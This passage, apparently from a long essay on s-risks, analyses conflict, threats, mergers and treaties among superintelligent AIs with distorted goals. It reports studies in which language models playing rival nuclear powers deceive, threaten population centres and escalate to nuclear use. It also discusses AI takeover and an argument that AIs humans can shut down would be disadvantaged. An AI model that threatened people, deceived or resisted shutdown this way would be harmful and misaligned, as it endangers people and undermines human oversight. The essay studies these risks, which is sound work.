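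Some measures for that early period are simpler. Clifton suggests writing a manual that tells human overseers what kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their AI, so that the AI doesn't lock itself into a disastrous commitment before anyone has thought it through. DiGiovanni adds that laboratories could coordinate, because AIs trained independently might have incompatible standards for bargaining. But if closer coordination led AIs to learn bargaining from the same methods, they might also share a mistaken idea of welfare.

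It isn't clear how much these measures would add to ordinary alignment work. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out several conditions such work must meet to be effective. There would be less need for it if AIs that did what their makers intended would avoid these conflicts anyway. But surrogate goals might be especially useful if alignment failed. If developers had built one into an AI that turned out to be distorted, its rivals might threaten clouds instead of the people it wanted to keep.

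### How current models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states, since they can't observe superintelligences bargaining. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

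On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more violent. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

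Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those at least as severe as tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. In one game, Gemini threatened to launch everything at its opponent's population centres unless the opponent stopped all operations, a threat that held millions of people hostage.

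If de-escalation counted as yielding, both rates would be just high enough to make threats worthwhile in the hostage example, where the threshold is about 17%. An opponent can become less violent without giving up anything, though. But a threat that usually fails can still be worth making, and each failure may mean that someone gets hurt.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It was usually restrained when it had plenty of time, and its opponents took advantage of that. When a deadline made defeat look certain, it escalated much further, and opponents that had come to expect restraint were unprepared. A safety test with no time pressure might therefore miss how an AI would behave when it is short of time and about to lose.

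The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that accidents could only make actions more violent and that the game rewarded aggression. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear strikes or anything worse in at most 11% of its actions. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident in every result.

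Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but reveal little about how humans would behave in a crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because strategists have published more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and models learn from those statements.

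Models chose nuclear options much less often when researchers asked them for single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. But all five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

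The language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended one far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The models were given a game in which two imaginary countries compete for a resource called oranium. Only one country has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys the other country and wins the game.

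We can learn very little about superintelligence from these experiments. If a model's choice changes with the language of the prompt or from one run to the next, it probably doesn't reflect a settled policy. The models were also playing roles that researchers had written for them, while a contentment maximiser would be bargaining over something it wanted. Payne's game gave the players no way to prove a commitment or inspect each other, so it can't show whether those abilities would prevent wars. But the models in it did deceive and threaten each other without detailed instructions to do so, which makes it harder to assume that AIs will be peaceful by default.

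### Would a singleton end the danger?

A singleton has no rival within its domain that could threaten it or that it would need to threaten. A singleton with a distorted goal might still keep people in misery for the sake of that goal, but it wouldn't need to hurt them to put pressure on an AI with sound goals.

A single superintelligence could stop wars and threats among the agents it ruled, but only if its goal gave it a reason to. For example, an AI that maximised the contentment of only certain people would protect them, but it might ignore a gang that took other people hostage.

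A singleton could still come into conflict with powers outside its domain. DiGiovanni warns that hostile encounters between civilisations settling space could cause s-risks if they failed to cooperate. Two singletons that began too far apart to affect each other might eventually expand until they met, and they could then fight with the resources of millions of stars. If the other civilisation cared about minds like ours, a singleton from Earth with distorted goals would have billions of potential hostages.

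Distance would also make incompatible commitments more likely. Since a distant ship couldn't wait for an answer from home, its makers would have to decide before it left how it should bargain, without knowing whom it would meet or what the other side had already committed to.

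## Would a multipolar world last?

If one power eventually takes over, wars and threats between powers end, but so does any protection that the losers gave to people in the winner's territory. The winner might well be an AI with distorted goals. Suppose its rivals halve the suffering in its territory for a century, and it then defeats them and rules the same number of people for a million years. The rivals would have prevented only about 0.005% of the total suffering. But people who lived and died in that century would have suffered half as much, so the AI's later victory matters mainly to those who care about future generations.

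### The singleton hypothesis

In 2005 Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. People have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and a singleton would continue the trend. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a large domain easier to control. A breakthrough in AI might give one power a lead it could use to stop others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton because separate powers can't solve problems such as arms races. A catastrophe could strengthen that wish, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

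Bostrom also names some forces that could help a multipolar world last. Cryptography may make central control harder. People may resist creating a singleton if it looks too costly or dangerous, and anyone who tried to create one by force would face opponents who still had significant power.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it may seem. States often grew to defend themselves against other states, and that pressure would disappear once no other states remained. The trend would also fit a world that stopped consolidating at three or four blocs.

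Online debates in 2025 and 2026 have focused on a more direct argument. For a balance to last for ever, hostile powers would have to keep pace through every new generation of AIs and weapons, or any power that gained a decisive lead would have to decline to use it. Even a small risk of breakdown adds up. A balance with a 5% chance of breaking down each decade has a 60% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

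Critics reply that rule by one power may seem natural only because central control is easier to imagine. In the early 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end in world government, human extinction or a population collapse. None of these happened, and sovereign states have coexisted since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Those who expect a single power answer that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at that time, and about seven share the same land today. They also think that the nuclear standoff survived partly because nobody developed a reliable missile defence, and that a superintelligence might develop one.

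The 0.6% figure holds only if the risk never falls. If the risk started at 5% and halved every decade, the balance would have about a 90% chance of lasting for ever. A lasting balance therefore needs something that makes breakdown steadily less likely, such as a treaty nobody can break or defences nobody can beat. Otherwise, one power may win, or the powers may merge first.

### If one power wins

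If a sound AI won, it would free the contentment maximiser's subjects, though perhaps only after a terrible war, but if the contentment maximiser won, it would put implants in the sound AI's people too. If all the AIs are equally likely to be distorted and equally likely to win, a distorted singleton is as likely as if one AI had ruled from the start, so the balance of power would only have delayed that risk.

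A distorted AI might have better odds than its rivals if spending less on its people let it grow faster. If the contentment maximiser and a sound AI started with economies of equal size, and the maximiser's grew by 10% a year while the sound AI's grew by 9%, the maximiser's would be about 2.5 times as large after a century. A sound AI could respond by asking its people to live more modestly until the danger had passed.

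One power might come to dominate without a war. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead could claim those resources first and then outgrow everyone else.

Some people who expect a single power to dominate hope that it will pause AI development. They suggest that many copies of a roughly human-level AI could keep the peace and stop anyone from building a superintelligence. This narrow task should be easier to specify than human welfare, and a pause of decades would give people time to find a distorted goal before it became permanent. But the dominant power would have to resist the temptation to continue development, and a pause would come too late if that power was already a superintelligence with distorted goals.

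### How a merger solves the problem of trust

Powers that don't know which of them will win have a reason to settle beforehand. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs in this position to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. If they merge, they avoid some of that but have to watch managers and staff who have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI and giving it everything they own. If their goals are to maximise $U_A$ and $U_B$, the successor could maximise

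$$wU_A + (1-w)U_B,$$

where the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, depends on how strong A's bargaining position is.

Each AI needs to check the successor's goal only once, while they are building it together. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The AIs could also hand over their assets to the successor gradually, so that neither is ever at the other's mercy. After the transfer, neither can break its promise because neither controls anything. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

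*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* cites a theorem by John Harsanyi that supports using a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If the parties agree on how likely each outcome is, no change to a policy that maximises such a sum can make one party better off without making another worse off.

But a weighted sum doesn't always give both parties a reason to join. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither places any value on a smaller share. A successor that added the two goals together would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed and abandon the other, so the AI with the worse chance would refuse to merge. The two could instead toss a coin they both trusted and give the successor the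 winner's goal. If a sound AI and a contentment maximiser did this, the coin toss would decide which goal shaped the future of everyone in both territories.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination uses up 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 units from its own guess. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from trying one, less than the 2 it would use up, so it would leave the safe shut. Each AI therefore prefers to stay separate.

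Future AIs may not be able to merge so neatly. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may have no explicit goal functions to add together, and compares reading another AI's code to looking at a person's MRI scan. AIs could still negotiate over how to train a successor, but they would be less sure of the result.

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging makes AIs more powerful, AIs that humans can still correct would be at a disadvantage.

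States could also begin by building a joint AI. In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD proposes that the United States and China create one superintelligence influenced by both countries' values. This would avoid war and threats between two camps, and no separate body would have to enforce the deal. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, would rather they agreed not to build a superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. His caution seems wise if near misses are likely, because a joint AI that misunderstood welfare would be a singleton with distorted goals from the start.

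### Buying an end to suffering

Parties with different values can often do better by making a deal than by fighting, even if fighting destroys nothing. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control of the future. Each values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the welfarists could agree to leave the large animals that the ecologists love and remove mostly insects, which might be worth 60 to each side.

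The stronger side usually gets more. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and a deal worth $x$ to the welfarists can be worth up to $100 - x^2/100$ to the ecologists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide the gains, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. By Tomasik's calculation, the welfarists get about 34, compared with 20 from fighting, and the ecologists get about 88, compared with 80. The animals have no bargaining power, so they benefit only because the welfarists care about them.

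*Moral Trade* describes trades like this, in which people with different moral views each do something the other values. For example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty, so he gives up meat and in return she gives money to fight poverty. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to digital minds. If improving their lives uses few resources, a minority that cares about them could persuade an indifferent majority to do it.

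Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs its factories with digital minds that suffer. Switching to painless software would reduce its output by 2 units, and a sound AI would give up to 40 units to end the suffering. Any transfer between 2 and 40 units leaves both better off. If they split the gain of 38 equally, the sound AI gives 21.

A merger could end the suffering without a payment. If the successor gives weight $w$ to the sound AI's goal and $1-w$ to the paperclip maximiser's, measured in the same units, it will switch to painless software when

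$$40w > 2(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{21}.$$

A sound AI with only 5% of the weight could therefore end all of this suffering, but the result depends on what the parties want.

| Parties | Loss to one side from ending the suffering | Gain to the other | Possible price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser and sound AI | 2 | 40 | 2 to 40 |
| SignFlip AI and sound AI | 40 | 40 | None that benefits both |
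| Paperclip maximiser and staple maximiser | 2 | 0 | None |

The SignFlip AI's goal is the suffering itself, so it would lose as much from ending the suffering as the sound AI would gain. A successor merged from the two AIs would end the suffering only if the sound AI had more than half the weight. Offering the SignFlip AI more resources wouldn't help, because it would use them to cause suffering somewhere else.

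A sound AI could trade resources to the contentment maximiser in return for better treatment of the people it rules, but some improvements would take far more resources than others. The maximiser's score doesn't depend on whether an implant hurts. If a painless implant kept readings above 80 but used enough extra resources to reduce the maximiser's population by 2%, the sound AI could offer to supply those resources. Freeing people would take more. Suppose the sound AI tried to get a billion people released, and only 300 million of them would still have readings above 80 once they were free. To keep its score, the maximiser would demand enough resources to support 700 million new people with implants, so the number under its rule would fall by only 300 million.

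If none of the parties to a deal cares about suffering, none will give anything up to reduce it. If the paperclip and staple maximisers merged, their successor's goal would give suffering no weight, and there might be no outside power left to renegotiate the deal. Forethought therefore treats concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade. If each party has an independent 10% chance of caring about suffering, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two parties and 65% with ten.

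### If the powers divide the world

Instead of merging, the powers could each take a share of the world and agree not to interfere in the others' shares. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows why human governments might want such a deal. Suppose the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning the contest for superintelligence. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each values resources on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000.

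Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. The gains from a deal shrink as it becomes clearer who will win, so waiting is risky.

The contentment maximiser would have less interest in a compromise because it values resources by how many people they can support. Twice the resources would support about twice as many people, so it would value the gamble at its average, 5,000.5 units, and slightly prefer it to a certain 5,000. If war destroyed a tenth of the prize, the gamble would be worth about 4,500 and the AI would accept the split. Tomasik notes that some agents might value resources more than proportionally. If value rises with the square of resources, an even chance of everything is worth twice as much as a certain half, so even a fairly destructive war might not deter such an agent.

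The powers would also need a way to enforce the treaty. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AIs to uphold it, and let each other verify this. Neither government could then break the treaty, because its own forces would refuse to help. This would require much better methods than anyone has now for understanding what an AI is trying to do.

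A treaty like this could last indefinitely and still be disastrous for the contentment maximiser's subjects. If it forbade intervention and required the return of refugees, they would have no more chance of rescue or escape than under a singleton. In the earlier illustration where racing made distortion more likely, several powers would then be worse than a singleton even without conflict.

A sound AI could demand better terms, such as inspections, painless implants and the right to leave. It would have to demand them before signing, because it could no longer threaten to intervene once the treaty took effect. It might accept a worse deal if the alternative was a war it would probably lose. Forethought also suggests giving agreements an expiry date. This would let the sound AI bargain again later, but it might also give the contentment maximiser a time to attack.

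Space colonisation makes the choice more urgent because, Tomasik argues, the universe is easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-copying probes. Each party could get its own region, or all of them could agree on one set of instructions for every probe. Common instructions could apply a sound AI's concern for suffering everywhere, whereas separate regions might limit it to that AI's own region, and the contentment maximiser could fill whole galaxies with people wearing implants. Tomasik doubts that any agreement could hold for billions of years, because distant colonies would probably develop different values and might eventually fight.

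### Could a standoff hold without a treaty?

A standoff could last if neither side could ever gain by attacking. Forethought describes an arrangement in which two powers grow at the same rate and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly on this principle. By limiting missile defences, it kept each country vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

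Very strong defences could also keep the peace. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which would let their first owners hold them indefinitely. Rescuers then couldn't defeat a distorted AI that had claimed a system first, although without a treaty people could still leave and other powers could refuse to trade with it.

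Some people doubt that powerful AIs would want to attack. A takeover is risky, and an AI might get most of what it wants by working and trading within the law. Stealing from weaker parties would also set a dangerous precedent, since the AI might one day be weaker than a newer model. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes a related argument by Robin Hanson, who hopes that AIs will use the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with humans. People could then live comfortably on their property, like retirees in a foreign country.

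The essay itself is more pessimistic, arguing that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone laws that also protect humans. Even if the laws survived, they might not help people under a distorted AI. The contentment maximiser's subjects might own nothing, and laws that respected each power's territory would protect the maximiser's control over them.

How long AIs kept to the law would depend partly on how quickly one of them pulled ahead. Suppose two AIs share the world's resources, war would destroy a fifth of them, and each AI values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI with a share $s$ gains by attacking if its chance of victory $q$ satisfies

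$$0.8q > s.$$

If its chance of victory equals its share, it never attacks. But a small lead in resources may bring a larger advantage in war. Suppose

$$q = \frac{s^3}{s^3 + (1-s)^3}.$$

With 55% of the resources, the stronger AI has a 65% chance of winning a war and can expect to end it with about 52% of the original resources, so it doesn't attack. With 60%, it has a 77% chance of winning and can expect to end with about 62%, so it attacks.

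The weaker AI then has a reason to strike first, as with any expected shift in power. It can expect about 28% if it attacks while it has 45% of the resources, but only about 18% if it waits until its share falls to 40% and its rival attacks.

Judging by these invented numbers, the case for peaceful trade seems strongest when leads are small or slow to grow, or when a leader can bind itself not to use its advantage. Fast progress in AI would make small or slow-growing leads less likely. A balance of power without treaties or very strong defences therefore looks short-lived, perhaps lasting years or decades rather than centuries, although nobody has evidence about powers of this kind.
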